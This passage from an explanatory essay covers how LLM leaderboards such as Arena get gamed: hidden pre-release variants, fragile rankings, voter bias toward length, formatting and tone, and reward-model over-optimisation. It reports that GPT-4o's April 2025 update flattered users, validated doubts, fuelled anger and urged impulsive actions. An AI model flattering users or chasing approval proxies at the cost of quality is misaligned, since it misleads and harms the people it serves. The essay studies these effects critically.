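Arena answered that the effect of pre-release testing is small and temporary. It objected that the original plot was based only on numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 1200 and a variance that the researchers picked arbitrarily, so the variance determined the gain. The revised simulation generates battles and fits the Bradley-Terry model, but its result still depends on how much the variants are assumed to differ.

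Arena simulated identical variants, starting from real Arena data, and found an excess of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is close to the 14 points calculated above. Ties may explain much of the difference, because they count as half a win and so vary less than wins and losses. If a third of battles end in a tie, the standard error drops to 5.2 points and the excess to about 12.

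Arena's short technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* also distinguishes variants that score higher because they are better from those that score higher because they got luckier votes, a difference the simulation blurs. It argues that only the luck is a problem and that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job".

Arena correctly says that the luck then disappears as the released model collects new votes, but the speed depends on how many votes were used to choose the model. If the leaderboard pools old and new votes, a model chosen on 3,000 votes still has 60% of its initial lucky excess after 2,000 new votes, and 10% after 27,000. The note assumes at least 3,000 votes per model, but Arena had been announcing pre-release models once they reached 2,000, and the Aya intervals correspond to only about 1,000.

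In its reply, Arena said it planned to mark a new model's score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes, if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The label would help readers at launch, when a score gets the most attention. But the threshold of ten is hard to justify, because the top score among ten identical copies with 2,000 votes each is already inflated by 12 points, compared with about 16 for 27 copies.

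The two sides also disagree about access. Arena says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024, that any provider may submit as many variants as capacity allows, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025. Singh and colleagues infer from the absence of academic labs that only some providers knew of the option. As Arena points out, large companies have more variants to test, so unequal counts don't establish which providers were told about it.

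Arena has the better case on how much luck inflates the top score. With thousands of votes per variant, vote noise alone couldn't plausibly add 100 points. Singh and colleagues are right that choosing the top score inflates it, that readers can't correct for this without knowing about the losing variants, and that a developer with a single entry gets no such inflation. They are also right that private testing brings a large advantage, though most of it comes from finding a variant that voters really prefer.

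Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish the scores of all tested variants and to limit how many a provider may test, for example to three at a time. Publishing the losing scores would let outsiders apply shrinkage. A limit would reduce real gains as well as luck. In the example above, a developer allowed three variants in total instead of 27 would gain 2 points from luck instead of 5, but only 12 real points instead of 28. Arena could remove the luck and keep the real gain by scoring a released model only on votes cast after the developer had chosen it.

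### How many hidden variants a lead can bear

Readers of a leaderboard usually see one score per model and don't know how many variants the developer tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) ask how many hidden variants a developer could have tried before a published lead stops being good evidence that the developer has a better model than its rival.

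One can calculate how often the best of several hidden variants would show a given lead by luck in the worst case, where every variant is exactly as good as the rival. The lead is measured as *z*, its size divided by its standard error. In an ordinary test at the 5% level, a single model needs a *z* above 1.64. For the same test, the best of ten independent variants needs about 2.45, and the best of 27 about 2.73.

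The errors in variants' scores can be correlated. On a test with fixed questions, related models tend to get the same questions right, so a lucky set of questions helps all of them and each extra variant does less to inflate the top score. Depending on how closely the variants' scores move together, 27 of them may require the same lead as 5 to 19 independent ones. On Arena, each variant gets its own battles, with different prompts and voters. Yang and Chen fitted the Bradley-Terry model to 135,632 public battles and found almost no correlation between the errors of models from the same provider. Arena is therefore close to the case of independent errors, where each extra variant inflates the top score most, though they present this as an illustration because they didn't reproduce Arena's full method.

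In that data the first-placed model's lead had a *z* of 2.47. It passes the ordinary test and would just pass one that allowed for ten hidden variants, but not one that allowed for 27. Failing the stricter test means that luck could have produced the lead if someone had tried 27 variants, not that anyone did or that the lead is false.

Their method also requires that the developer fixed the set of variants before seeing any scores. It doesn't apply if a company uses one round of votes to build the next round of variants, as in the repeated selection described earlier.

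Most leads are too small for hidden variants to matter. Apart from the first-place lead and one other, the leads between neighbouring models near the top of the Arena data had *z* values between 0.04 and 1.4, too low to pass even the ordinary significance test. Yang and Chen found that only 3 of 394 leads between neighbouring models from different providers passed that test on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by fixed questions.

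### Two votes out of 57,477

Near-ties like these can make a ranking fragile. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change first place. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removed the votes that contribute most, and recalculated the scores exactly. The exact recalculation ensures that any change the method reports is real, but the method can still miss a fragile ranking.

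In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two votes made two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. In both votes, a leading GPT-4 version had lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Such upsets move a score more than expected results do. If a model has 5,000 votes, mostly from even matches, removing one loss in a battle it had a 95% chance of winning raises its score by about 0.13 points. Two such removals can therefore close a gap of about a quarter of a point. By comparison, the vote noise in the gap between two such models is about 7 points.

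The order of the two GPT-4 versions therefore meant very little. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, concludes in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that if first place depends on two or three votes, one can't assume the top model will consistently outperform the others in use. She is right, although readers can already see this from the confidence intervals.

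Huang and colleagues removed the two most damaging votes. Removing two random votes would be very unlikely to have the same effect, since most votes don't involve either model, so the result doesn't mean that Arena scores as a whole are unstable. They also didn't study an attack, in which someone adds false votes.

It is also weak evidence that the votes are bad. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 examine the two decisive votes, and it classified both as atypical of what users would prefer, so those two may well have been mistakes. But rankings can be this fragile without any bad votes. In a dataset of 109,892 NBA games, which involve no voting, removing 17 games was enough to change the top team.

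Other leaderboards were somewhat more robust. Removing 28 of 29,845 votes changed first place on Vision Arena, and removing 61 of 24,469 changed it on Search Arena. On MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, changing first place required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that the questions and judges made MT-bench more robust. That may be true, but MT-bench also compared only six models, and their results show that rankings are more robust when the gaps between scores are larger.

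Arena ranks models by confidence intervals instead of bare scores, but this doesn't entirely solve the problem. Huang and colleagues found cases where one model ranked first alone under such a ranking but tied for first after they removed a few votes. Any rule that turns scores into ranks has a cut-off, and some models will be close to it.

A near-tie does little harm to a developer choosing between variants. If two variants are a quarter of a point apart in the long run, picking the wrong one lowers the long-run score by a quarter of a point. The harm is greater when customers or journalists treat first place as a large achievement.

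### Vote noise and voter bias

So far "real" has meant that a lead would last if more people voted. Such a lead may still be worth nothing to users, because voters can favor a variant for something about its answers that doesn't help them. Arena, however, claims that any non-trivial boost in score has to come from "substantial model improvements".

The example with 27 variants can be extended to include voters' biases. Suppose long-run scores vary for two independent reasons: differences in real value, with a standard deviation of 12 points, and differences in how well the variants suit voters' biases, with a standard deviation of 9. The combined standard deviation is still 15 points, since 12² + 9² = 15². With 3,000 votes, the winner's measured score is still 33 points above average, but that lead now combines real value, fit with voters' biases, and chance in the votes.

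| Part of the winner's lead | Points | After unlimited fresh votes |
|---|---|---|
| Real value | 18 | 18 |
| Voter bias | 10 | 10 |
| Vote noise | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 33 | 28 |

With fresh votes, the winner's score falls to 28 and levels off. More than a third of the remaining lead has no value to users.

Collecting more votes before choosing doesn't solve this either. With unlimited votes for all 27 variants, the winner would lead by 30 points on average, about 19 from real value and 11 from voter bias. Users would get slightly more value than with fewer votes, but also slightly more of whatever voters wrongly favour.

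Shrinkage has the same limitation if the developer estimates the spread from votes alone. A factor of 0.85 removes the vote noise but counts the bias as value. Removing the bias as well would require a factor of 0.54, but the developer can't learn this from any number of votes, because spreads of 12 points in value and 9 in bias produce the same spread of scores as 15 points in value and no bias. The developer needs a second measure whose errors are unrelated to the voters' tastes, such as expert checks of the answers or a record of whether users got their work done.

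## Causal effects: length, formatting and tone that win votes without better answers

A voter can see at once how long an answer is and how neatly it is laid out, but checking its facts may take an hour. Many voters therefore seem to use length and layout as cues to quality. This is often sensible, because a model that knows more about a subject tends to write more about it and organise it better. But a developer can also add length and headings directly, for example by training on votes. If this wins votes without improving the answers, it is a causal Goodhart effect.

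### Picking long answers and making answers long

Suppose that among a company's unaltered variants, length and quality are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5. A variant whose answers are one standard deviation longer than average will then be half a standard deviation better on average. A developer who picks it because voters like long answers therefore gets some quality too. Part of its lead in votes comes from voter bias, so the effect is regressional. If the developer instead tells an average variant to pad its answers to the same length, voters who judge by length will reward it just as much, but the expected gain in quality is zero.

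Padding also makes length a less reliable sign of quality for everyone. If length and quality have a correlation of 0.5, the longer of two answers is better 67% of the time. If developers pad answers by amounts that are unrelated to quality and vary as much as the natural lengths do, the correlation drops to 0.35 and the longer answer is better 62% of the time.

Selection doesn't always improve quality, though. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all strongly favour lists, links, bold text and emojis. They report that training on preferences easily exploits these biases, because changing an answer's format is usually easier than improving the answer. Best-of-*n* sampling, in which a model writes several answers and a reward model picks one, also exploits them, even though it doesn't alter the answers. Presumably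 one model's answers to the same prompt differ more in layout than in quality, so choosing among them can't improve quality much.

### How style control works

In 2024 LMSYS tried to explain why GPT-4o-mini ranked higher on Arena, and Claude lower, than many people's experience suggested. Its method, style control, estimates how much style affects votes and removes that effect from the scores.

LMSYS first measured four features of each answer: its length in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature it then calculated the relative difference between the two answers in a battle:

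$$\frac{\text{feature}_A-\text{feature}_B}{\text{feature}_A+\text{feature}_B}$$

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, and answers of 40 and 20 tokens by 0.33, though the gap is 20 tokens both times. LMSYS put the differences on a common scale, so that a value *z* of 1 means one standard deviation, and added them to the Bradley-Terry regression as four extra columns:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\xi_A-\xi_B+\gamma_1z_1+\gamma_2z_2+\gamma_3z_3+\gamma_4z_4)}}$$

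The regression estimates the models' strengths *ξ* and the style coefficients *γ* together. If longer answers tend to win regardless of which model wrote them, length gets a positive coefficient, and each model's strength is estimated with style held equal.

| Feature | Coefficient | In Arena points | Coefficient without the length term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 5 | 0.111 |
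| Headers | 0.024 | 4 | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 3 | 0.056 |

Between two equally strong models, an answer that is one standard deviation longer has a 56% chance of winning, the same advantage as 43 Arena points. The other features add very little once the regression includes length. Without length, lists looked much more important, mainly because answers with many lists are also long.

With all four controls, GPT-4o-mini fell from rank 6 to 11 and Grok-2-mini from 6 to 18, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16 to 10. A version of GPT-4o stayed first. The scores changed less than these ranks suggest because they were close together, with five models sharing sixth place in the raw ranking.

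### Tone

In 2025 Arena extended the regression to emojis and tone, after noticing that newer models wrote more emotionally. It used Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify the tone of the answers on a five-step scale. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask for insults with prompts like "Roast me".

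These win rates don't control for which model wrote the answer. If the stronger models of the time were also more cheerful, part of the 64% reflects their strength. The regression does control for the model, and positive tone still had a strong positive effect. With tone, emojis and formatting controlled for, Claude 3.7 rose, while Grok-3 and Meta's experimental Llama 4 entry fell. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena called the Llama 4 entry a model customised "to optimize for human preference".

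### The present method and the newest coefficients

Arena's ranking code is now public. The announcement, LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, describes a Bradley-Terry model with an extension for extra features. The company uses this extension for its style-controlled leaderboards. The basic method is therefore the same as in 2024, but Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists some adjustments. In August 2025, for example, Arena made the plain Bradley-Terry model the default for its search leaderboard because style affected votes differently there.

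In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it turns into battles partway through. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term to correct for each of these new biases. Correcting for the left-hand bias is uncontroversial because an answer's position doesn't affect its quality, whereas extra length may well make an answer better.

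The newest style coefficients for human votes come from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent fitted a similar regression to 127,092 of its votes in *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), adding extra terms for vocabulary, readability and sentence length. A difference of one standard deviation was associated with 11% higher odds of winning for bold text, 8% for length and 17% for variety of vocabulary.

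By comparison, the 2024 coefficient for length corresponds to 28% higher odds. This difference doesn't show that voters have stopped caring about length, because LMSYS used relative differences and the French study used absolute ones, and the voters and models also differed. Length had a larger coefficient in the French data until the researchers added the language measures, which overlap with it. The coefficient for lists had mostly disappeared in the same way in 2024. Coefficients for single features depend so much on what else is in the regression that a developer shouldn't read them as the effect of adding more bold text.

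In the French data, bold text was also associated with 16% higher odds of winning in conversations with a single exchange, but only 3% higher odds in longer ones. The association for vocabulary barely changed, from 16% to 14%. This is what one would expect if bold text mostly impresses people who vote at a glance. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who continue may differ in other ways from those who stop.

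Style control can change rankings substantially. The full set of controls moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. On Compar:IA's own leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

### What style control may remove by mistake

All these results are observational, since nobody assigned styles to answers at random. Even if voters ignored length and judged only completeness, the regression would give length a positive coefficient, because complete answers tend to be longer and a single strength per model can't capture how completeness varies from prompt to prompt. Style control would then penalise models for being thorough. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which may make an answer both longer and more likely to be right.

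The French results suggest that some of this happens. Among shorter answers, a one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with 45% higher odds of winning, compared with only 6% among longer answers. Extra length probably matters more where answers often leave something out. Adjusting for length with a single coefficient penalizes a needed explanation as much as a third closing paragraph of the same length.

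The deduction may also be the wrong size. The regression gives each model its own strength, so the style coefficients come from how a model's results vary with the style of its answers from battle to battle. Style control then uses these coefficients to correct for lasting differences between models. Extra length may be useful when a model writes more than usual on a hard prompt, and may be just a habit when a model writes at length on every prompt, but the same coefficient applies to both.

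Zilinskas and colleagues found that controlling for formatting lowered the leaderboard ranking's correlation with all seven benchmarks they checked, though each difference was small enough to be chance. If style control mainly removed bias, the controlled ranking should agree better with tests that have right answers. The correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after controlling for formatting and 0.64 after controlling for everything.

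This is weak evidence that style control removes some real differences in ability from the ranking, because the comparison with the Epoch index covered only 38 models and did not include GPT-5.3, which jumped 46 places. Still, it is a reason not to treat the controlled ranking as the true one. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, which seems right.

### Cues outside the regression

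Style control also changes which cues help a model's ranking. When the regression controls for bold text, using more of it should on average not raise a model's score, but a cue that wins votes and is left out of the regression still does.

One such cue is waiting time. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard based on votes inside the company's own chat application. Users tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load, and Scale AI suspects that they take the wait as a sign of careful thought. When it controlled for loading time alone, the slower "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from second place to seventh. Longer answers also did well, as on Arena. The left-hand answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the right-hand one and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer.

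Other leaderboards have added their own terms. *MedArena* (2026), which compares models by clinicians' votes, includes one for whether an answer contains citations. The list of possible terms is open-ended, and someone has to notice each cue before adding a term for it.

It is less clear that developers have moved from controlled cues to uncontrolled ones. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) compared Arena answers from the summer of 2024 with answers from April to July 2025. The share with emojis rose from 2% to 15%, the share with tables from 2% to 10%, and the share with a positive tone from 12% to 18%. The 2024 style control covered none of these. But it did cover length and bold text, which also increased. Average length rose from 563 tokens to 995, and the number of bold passages roughly tripled. These controlled cues may have increased because developers care more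 about raw votes or their own users' ratings than about the controlled ranking, or because the newer models gave answers that needed more explanation.

Since July 2026, Arena has also used reward models based on its users' votes to rank models, according to its *Product Changelog*. If these reward models share the bias toward lists and emojis that Zhang and colleagues found in others, lists and emojis will raise a model's ranking there too, unless Arena corrects for them.

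### Experiments on human raters

A randomised trial is the obvious way to test whether style itself wins votes. Researchers would show voters the same answer with and without bold text or padding, and count the votes. LMSYS said in 2024 that it looked forward to running such trials. In September 2026 Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for an experiment that varies presentation while holding content fixed.

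In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had crowd workers, experts and language models compare machine-generated answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors.

The result for short answers is hard to interpret because shortening an answer also removes content. A long answer with one mistake may be more useful than a correct one that omits half the steps. The result for grammar is more telling because bad grammar usually leaves the facts intact, so a reader who wanted to learn something but preferred a fluent answer with false facts seems to have made a mistake.

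Wu and Aji then had raters judge separate aspects of the answers instead of giving one overall verdict. This significantly improved the language models' evaluations, especially on factual accuracy, but not the crowd workers'. The crowd workers' result suggests that they often missed the errors, rather than noticing them and deciding they didn't matter.

None of this shows what happens when a developer changes a model to suit voters. Singh and colleagues provide more direct evidence from an experiment in which they trained models on Arena data. But the models may have learned what Arena's visitors ask about as well as how they like answers laid out, so style may not account for the whole gain in win rate.

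### Style as part of the goal

Much of this may not be a Goodhart effect. Someone repairing a bicycle from instructions on a phone is better off with numbered steps than with a dense paragraph of the same facts. A friendly tone may keep a beginner from giving up. If the goal is a model's real value to its users, readability and pleasantness are part of that value, and a developer who trains for them has improved the model. On this view, style control removes something users were right to vote for.

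Caoui's study treats each Arena vote as a consumer's choice between two products, with the option of rejecting both. It uses these votes to estimate how much users value a model's abilities and the style of its answers, allowing tastes to vary with the prompt. Caoui then calculates that users were between 38% and 54% better off with the models available in July 2025 than with those of a year before, depending on whether they pick the best model for each question or stay with one company.

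For the average user, 61% of that gain came from improvements in model intelligence, which Caoui measures by benchmark scores, reasoning ability and context length. The remaining 39% came from style, meaning tone, readability and formatting. Intelligence accounted for 71% of the gain in coding and 68% in mathematics. In practical guidance, style accounted for 44% to 47%. If these estimates are right, a leaderboard that removes the effect of style leaves out a large part of what users gained.

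However, the estimates assume that people vote for what is good for them. If a voter picks a wrong answer because it looks thorough, the calculation counts that as a gain in welfare. It can therefore measure how much voters like style, but not whether style benefits them. Caoui also infers whether an answer is correct from the model's general abilities. If a model's better answers are also its better-formatted ones, the calculation may credit formatting with value that came from content.

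Caoui also found that voters strongly disliked tentative answers, which shows why the assumption matters. A confident answer is more pleasant to read, but when the facts are uncertain, the hedge is part of the information. A developer who trains a model to drop those hedges will win votes but leave users worse informed.

Even experts don't reliably vote for the answer they consider safer. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 choices by clinicians, who also rated the answers for accuracy and harmlessness. In a substantial share of cases, the preferred answer had scored no higher on safety than the rejected one. Surface features explained slightly more of the choices than the safety ratings did. But the researchers counted clarity and completeness as surface features along with length, and a doctor has good reason to want a complete answer. This makes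 the finding less damning, and it partly supports the view that presentation has real value.

A reasonable way to divide the cases is by whether voters would keep their preference after checking the answers. The cyclist would still want numbered steps. Someone who chose the longer answer because it seemed more thorough would probably change their mind after learning that the extra paragraphs repeated the first two. Flattery is harder to classify because it may change the user as well as their vote.

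A randomised trial that counted only votes could show whether bold text wins votes, but not whether it helps anyone. Researchers would also have to measure what readers do with the answers, such as how many people who asked how to fix a bicycle managed to fix it.

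## Extremal effects: approval pushed beyond the range where it tracked quality

In an extremal effect, raising a proxy may improve a model's answers up to a point and then make them worse. A developer who watches only the proxy won't notice the decline, because the proxy is still going up.

### A rise and fall with three answers

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example in which a model can write only three answers to a prompt. Quality is the chance that an answer is acceptable. The proxy is 60% quality and 40% a feature that raters reward but has no value in use. Flattery could be such a feature.

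| Answer | How often the model writes it | Quality | Flattery | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Flattering | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The proxy has a 0.88 correlation with quality across the answers the model normally writes, but the flattering answer has the highest proxy value and the lowest quality.

Now let the model write *n* answers and keep the one with the highest proxy value. The flattering answer wins if it turns up even once, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The fair answer wins only if all *n* are fair, which has probability 0.49ⁿ. Otherwise the good answer wins. The average quality of the winner is therefore

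$$0.4 + 0.5\times 0.98^{n} - 0.3\times 0.49^{n}$$

| Answers written | Chance that the flattering one wins | Average proxy | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| 19 | 32% | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 50 | 64% | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 200 | 98% | 0.64 | 0.41 |

At first, selection mostly replaces fair answers with good ones, and quality peaks at four or five answers. After that, hardly any fair answers remain, and selection mostly replaces good answers with flattering ones. By 19 answers, the user is no better off than with no selection. Between 5 and 200 answers, the proxy rises by only 0.02 while quality drops by half.

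Ordinary spot checks would probably not reveal the problem in advance. Someone who reads ten random answers has an 82% chance of seeing no flattering answers. If the flattering answer were ten times rarer, the decline would start later, but quality would still end up at 0.4.

Gans's own calculation is about training, which multiplies the chance of each answer by exp(proxy/*λ*) and then rescales the chances to add up to one. A smaller *λ* means stronger training. He shows that quality falls from 0.743 to 0.4 as *λ* approaches zero. With his numbers, quality first rises to about 0.86 before falling, so training produces the same curve as selection. Selection is the clearer example of an extremal effect because it doesn't change the model or its answers.

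Quality doesn't always fall under stronger selection. If the flattering answer had a quality of 0.95, more selection would only help. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) looked for the fall in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross. They paired true rewards with proxies that resembled them to varying degrees, then optimised the proxies increasingly hard. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. That share depends on the worlds and rewards they chose, so it doesn't estimate how often chat models are affected.

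Their geometric explanation is that early in training, an agent can usually improve both rewards at once, but it eventually reaches a limit on what is possible in its environment. After that, it can raise the proxy only by moving along that limit, which may lower the true reward. This is more likely the harder the agent optimises and the less closely the proxy resembles the true reward.

### Measured curves

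Researchers had often seen language models get worse when optimised too far, but they had rarely measured the effect, because measuring quality at each level of optimisation requires many human judgements. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. They then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels.

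The researchers optimised answers against each proxy in two ways, by picking the best of *n* answers and by reinforcement learning. Let *d* be the square root of the optimisation pressure in nats, measured between the model's answers before and after. The gold score, counted from its starting level, followed these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best of }n}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta \ln d)$$

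The coefficient *α* sets how steeply the gold score climbs at first, and *β* sets how strongly it bends down. Each method has its own pair of coefficients. The researchers chose the formulas by seeing which of several fitted, but they also tested the first formula on new data. After they fitted it to selections from up to 1,000 answers, it correctly predicted the gold score for selections from up to 60,000.

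Setting the slope to zero puts the peak for best of *n* at *d* = *α*/2*β*. The gold score returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the pressure. If quality peaked at the best of 19 answers, or 2 nats, a developer would have to pick from about 8,100 answers, or 8 nats, to lose the whole gain. Reinforcement learning loses the whole gain at *e* times its peak distance, or about 7.4 times the pressure. That doesn't make it safer, because it also needs far more nats for the same improvement. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score.

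Larger proxy models had a smaller *β*, so their curves bent down less. More training data also helped, although proxies with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Making the language model itself larger didn't move the peak much. A penalty for diverging from the original model only stopped training earlier on the same curve, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

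Gao and colleagues assign parts of the curve to the four Goodhart types. They interpret the gap between the proxy score's slope and *α* as a measure of regressional effects, which make the proxy score rise faster than the gold score from the start. They attribute the fall, represented by the bend *β*, mostly to extremal effects. Any causal effects would probably appear in the same gap as the regressional ones. The researchers think their models were too weak to cause adversarial effects.

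This assignment is an interpretation of two fitted numbers, and the researchers didn't run an experiment that removed one type of Goodhart effect and left the others. But the gold score also fell under best-of-*n* selection, which only picks among sampled outputs and alters nothing, so at least that fall can't be causal in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense. A heavy-tailed error could still produce it.

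The formula for reinforcement learning also gives an estimate of how much fresh feedback would help. Suppose a developer divides the training into *k* equal stages and trains a new reward model on new comparisons before each one. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances are additive, the final gold score rises by *βd* ln *k*. The retraining reduces the extremal loss but not the regressional loss. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it, and they expect it to fail if the stages become too short.

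A reward model trained on votes is a proxy for the votes, which are themselves a proxy for value to users. These curves show only how the first proxy fails. The gold model corresponds to the voters, so a falling gold score means that people would start to dislike the answers, which a developer could discover by collecting more votes. The experiment does not cover cases where people keep liking answers that have become worse for them, a limitation that Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

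### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They start from a theoretical model in which the quality of possible answers is normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*. If a developer has *M* comparisons and allows a pressure of at most *K* nats, the gain in average quality can't exceed

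$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where *p* is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

There are two limits because a developer can have too little pressure or too little information. With little pressure, the model stays close to its old answers however good the data are. With a lot of pressure, the data become the limit. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant, and the developer knows nothing about any others. At most, the developer can find the best of those 2*pM* answers, and the expected maximum of normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

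To test this, Aouad and colleagues had a reward model with 70 billion parameters label up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts from Arena. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They used each one to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score reached at any *n*. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √ln *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while a straight line in *M* explained only 57.1%. A curve in plain ln *M* explained 99.0%, too close to the square-root curve to tell which is right from that model alone. For the larger reward models, the square-root curve fitted better.

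Either way, extra votes soon add little. If the gain is proportional to √ln *M*, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by 40%, and Arena's growth from 240,000 votes to 82 million would raise it by about a fifth. The pressure that the data can support also grows slowly. Each doubling of the number of comparisons supports about 0.7 nats more, so a developer would roughly have to square the number of relevant comparisons to double the pressure safely.

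The main change from the earlier work is that the theory shows how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the data, so a developer could in principle set that amount before training. However, the theory is better at explaining why the gain levels off than why quality falls. It assumes a proxy that makes the best possible use of the data, and optimising such a proxy harder never lowers expected quality. The fall comes from the errors of real reward models. Like Gao and colleagues, Aouad and colleagues used a model in place of people. They also didn't train a language model against the proxy, and they leave both this training and the use of people to future work.

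### Training on Arena data

Singh and colleagues also trained models on Arena data, which is closer to what developers do. They fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter base model for the same number of steps. Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples, and the rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. Each copy then answered the 500 ArenaHard prompts, and GPT-4o judged its answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model of similar size.

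| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, fell slightly while the win rate doubled. Singh and colleagues therefore conclude that the gains are specific to Arena and don't carry over to general ability.

Arena objects that ArenaHard is a static set of 500 prompts with a language model as judge and no human votes, so the result is not evidence about scores on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation comes from models that hadn't been trained for this comparison, and training on Arena data could weaken it, as optimisation can with any proxy. If human voters agreed with the judge, GPT-4o, the rise from 23.5% to 49.9%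 would correspond to about 200 Arena points. Entering the three models in Arena battles would have shown whether voters agree.

Arena is therefore right that the size of the effect on its leaderboard is unknown, though it would be surprising if there were none. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of Arena's prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025, so a model trained on one month's prompts has an advantage in the next.

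The conclusion about general ability is weaker than it looks, because a multiple-choice exam can't show whether a model has become better at explaining things or following instructions, which many users want. The MMLU scores also don't fall steadily, since the model with the most Arena data did better than the one with 30%. The experiment doesn't show an extremal effect either, because the win rate was still rising at 70% and nobody measured whether the answers became more or less useful to users. It does show that training on Arena data can raise a vote-like score a lot while hardly changing the score on a knowledge test.

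### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented case of a model that became worse while users approved of it. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in the year before. It builds such updates by testing many small training changes separately and then combining them. This time the changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations) and fresher data.

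Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks probably made this worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Memory also seems to have increased sycophancy in some cases, though OpenAI has no evidence that it does so in general.

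Before launch, OpenAI's offline tests, which cover things like mathematics, coding and chat, looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. But some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before release, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't call it sycophantic, and some were more worried about its changed tone and style. OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the good test results and the positive response from users, and decided to launch the model.

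The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late that night OpenAI tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first, shorter account of the episode. In it, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

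### Was it extremal or causal?

There is a case for calling the incident extremal. Approval, and thumbs-down clicks in particular, had been a useful signal before, and some warmth and encouragement make an assistant better. OpenAI then pushed the model further towards approval than before, and quality fell while the A/B test results still looked good. Quality rises and then falls in the same way in the three-answer example, though here the proxy is users' reactions.

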